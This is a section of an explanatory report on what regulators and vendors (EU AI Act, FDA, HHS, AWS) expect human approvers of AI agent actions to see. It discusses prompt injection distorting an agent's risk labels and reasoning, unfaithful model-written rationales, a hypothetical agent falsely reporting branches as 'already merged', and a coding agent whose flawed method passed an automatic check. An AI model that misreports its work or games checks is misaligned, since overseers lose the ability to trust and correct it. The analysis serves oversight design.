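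## What do regulators and vendors expect approvers to read?

Vendors have to decide what to put in an approval prompt before researchers have established which text works best. In medicine and a few other sensitive areas, regulators already expect people to know certain things before they rely on software. A rule can require a vendor to show information, make it understandable, or prove that it improves decisions. EU law, US health rules and Amazon's guidance don't require that proof.

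### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for sensitive purposes such as sifting job applications, and AI safety components in some regulated products. An agent that tidies Git branches would normally not be high-risk. Having a person approve each decision doesn't exempt a system that is. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on a legal blog, quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

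The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the official text requiring providers (roughly, the companies that develop the systems) to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and "comprehensible to deployers" (the organisations that use the systems). The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and arrangements for human oversight. They resemble a long, fixed risk summary, but are addressed to the organisation, and the employee who approves a decision may never open them.

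According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an AI system's provider must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires an explanation of each output. Article 13 requires providers to describe explanation features only "where applicable", and Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools" as one thing that may help. A model-written rationale might count as such a tool. Both articles require information that people can understand, but neither requires anyone to check that they do understand it, or to show that a tool helps them catch mistakes. Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". A regulator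 might one day read that as a demand for better decisions, but the article doesn't set a measure for it.

The duty on automation bias is probably the weakest protection for an approver, because knowing about a danger doesn't keep people attentive. In Vance and colleagues' app store trial, students accepted more and more dangerous permissions over three weeks, yet still rated them as very worrying at the end. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act focuses on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A deployer that gives one employee hundreds of decisions a day can cause over-reliance even if the provider has warned that employee well.

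The Act prescribes how people must decide in one use of AI, which is identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

A second approver could help a lot if the two approvers made independent mistakes. Volunteers who saw Hossain and colleagues' consequence statement approved 24.2% of harmful proposals and 85.8% of harmless ones. If all proposals were equally hard to judge, two such people judging independently would both approve about 6% of the harmful proposals, but only about 74% of the harmless ones. If both read the same misleading rationale, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the second approver would help much less.

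None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| High-risk system | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Used for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a safety component | 2 August 2028 |
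| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The same regulation also softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Companies now have to take measures to support its development. For high-risk systems, however, the European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Under that standard, an employee who can't read a shell command would be a poor choice to approve one, even if it came with an explanation.

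### The FDA's independent review test

US law has a more specific test for software that advises clinicians. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance, explains that such software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, and it must support recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement. Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device under the FDA's oversight.

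One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure. The program names the practice guidelines it follows and describes how the patient's details match their criteria. It also reports whether any expected information was missing from the record. A kidney specialist can then check the match and decide whether the missing information matters.

A model-written rationale could supply some of what the FDA recommends:

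| What the clinician should receive | Could the model's own text supply it? |
|---|---|
| The intended users and patients, and the data the software needs | Yes, but the developer can write this once and check it |
| How the developer built and validated the method, with study results | The text can describe the studies, but somebody must have run them |
| How the patient's details led to the recommendation | Yes, if the account is accurate and the clinician can check it |
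| Missing or unexpected data | Sometimes, but software can compare the record with a list more reliably |

A fluent argument for a treatment would therefore be unlikely to satisfy the FDA's guidance by itself. A rationale that named the guideline, quoted the relevant test results and identified a missing one might do so as part of a larger package. The FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient, which is harder to achieve with a language model. A program with fixed rules can print the rule it used, but a language model's account may be unfaithful. If so, the clinician could still confirm from the guideline that the treatment is suitable, but would be wrong about how the software chose it. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may use other approaches that allow independent review.

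The FDA regards software for urgent decisions as failing the test, even if it explains its advice, because a clinician probably wouldn't have time to review the basis for that advice. One of its examples is an alarm for stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). An agent's request to delete branches can usually wait, so its approver has more time than a doctor in an emergency. But an approver with sixty prompts to answer in a morning may not review the basis for any of them.

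The FDA's test mostly concerns whether people can understand the information. The agency wants plain language, warns developers against overloading clinicians and notes that some developers may need to test whether their design works for users. But the criterion depends on what the software is *intended* to do, so a product can meet it even if many clinicians accept its advice without checking it. The study results that the FDA wants developers to describe cover the accuracy of the recommendations, not whether clinicians notice the wrong ones.

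### A standard label for predictive tools

Another part of the US health department has tried something closer to the fixed risk summary. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 standard pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and its known risks. The rule applies to tools such as sepsis alerts and scores that predict whether a patient will return to hospital.

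The HHS rule on algorithm transparency was meant to give clinicians a consistent set of facts for judging an algorithm's fairness, validity and safety. It covers certified software, which supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. Officials refer to its requirements as the "AI model card" requirements, according to *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), by the law firm Covington.

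The model card requirement is about to end. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC, the health IT office, proposed to "fully remove" the model cards, along with 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying software. The final version, announced on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It still removes the model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Most changes take effect 60 days after publication, on 27 December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026), so the requirement was still in force in early December.

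Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that officials justified the removal partly on the grounds that clinical utility hadn't been demonstrated. No published study appears to have measured how often clinicians opened the model cards or whether the cards changed their decisions. The requirement had applied for only about a year when the office proposed to drop it, so the missing evidence doesn't show that the cards were useless. The $1.55 billion in Pennic's title is the saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

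The rule required developers only to make information available, not to put it in front of someone about to decide. If clinicians behave like the software shoppers who almost never opened a licence agreement, few will have looked at it. A card might show that the developer tested a sepsis alert only on adults, which is a good reason not to use it on a children's ward. But because the card is a fixed summary, it can't show which of today's alerts are false.

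A hospital committee could make better use of the card by reading it once, before switching the tool on. Similarly, a security team could read fixed information about an agent, such as its known failures, before deciding which actions the agent may take. Approvers then wouldn't have to read the same facts above every command.

### What Amazon tells companies to show

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives the most detailed advice on what an approval prompt should contain. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that each request include the agent's reasoning, along with a description of the action, an assessment of its impact and a history of what the agent has done. A second AWS guide, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, warns that review is "a formality" when the reviewer sees only the proposed action, without the reasoning,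 data sources or possible consequences.

Hossain and colleagues' results support showing the history, but they are no evidence for showing the reasoning, which the experiment never isolated.

Amazon recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions need approval, because planted instructions could lead a model to label a dangerous request as low-risk. A model may contribute an opinion, but the rules must check it. Planted instructions could also distort the agent's reasoning, yet Amazon recommends showing that reasoning to the reviewer without a similar check. The history and data sources could expose a false statement, but only if the reviewer compares them with the reasoning.

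Amazon also doesn't specify who should write the impact assessment. It could be a consequence statement, but if the agent writes it as well as the reasoning, agreement between the two proves very little. For the branch deletion, an agent that wrongly concluded that everything was merged would write "already merged" under "reasoning" and "no work lost" under "impact".

Companies have to build most of this themselves. Amazon's ready-made confirmation step for agents passes along only the function's name and inputs, so the company's own application must add any other context. An application that showed only those details would make review a formality by the standard of Amazon's guide.

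Amazon and Anthropic agree that people shouldn't review everything. Amazon warns that doing so produces "rubber-stamp approvals", and recommends letting low-risk, reversible actions run without approval while people approve serious or irreversible ones. It also advises against granting permission for every future action of a given type. Anthropic similarly advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

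The companies differ more in how they treat the agent's own account. Anthropic hides it from its classifier, while Amazon wants a human reviewer to see it. Amazon's guides only require companies to show the recommended information in a form that highlights the key factors. They recommend watching for signs that reviewers are tired, but they don't recommend testing whether reviewers understand requests or refuse harmful ones.

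### A correct answer from the wrong method

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that these expectations place too much weight on the moment of approval. They say people can intervene usefully only if they know what a system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Vendors tend to add buttons for intervening and neglect the rest, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

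Their main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the automatic check. The researchers found the problem only when they examined how the agent had produced the number.

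Passi and Singh doubt that the agent's own account would solve this, and call asking an agent to narrate its actions a "poor, if not harmful, substitute" for reliable records. But complete records can also be unusable. In another study they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

They recommend showing the few signs that would reveal a serious problem. In a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something went wrong before the agent's main analysis. A specialist can check this at a glance without reading the agent's explanation. But smaller errors may not show up in the plot. If the agent confuses a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from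 one, every label can shift by a frame while the plot still looks plausible.

This is fieldwork, so it shows how oversight can fail but not how often. The laboratory also mostly checked agents' work afterwards instead of approving each step. Still, the fruit fly case shows that a prompt describing only consequences can miss a mistake. An approver would have read that the agent was about to save a results file, which was harmless in itself. To catch the mistake, the approver would have needed to see that the result came from one fly.

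Passi and Singh want oversight to improve what people can do in practice, and they ask more of companies than of approvers. They say vendors should make an agent's work easier to inspect, and organisations that use agents should give reviewers enough time, training and authority to act on what they find. Otherwise the approver becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

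Amazon's advice to log who approved each action could make this worse. If a user allowed the branch deletion because they read in the prompt that the branches were "already merged", a log with only their name and the time would make them look careless. Amazon also recommends storing the full context of each decision, including the agent's reasoning. That record would show that the agent supplied the false claim, so the rationale is worth keeping even if the approver never sees it.
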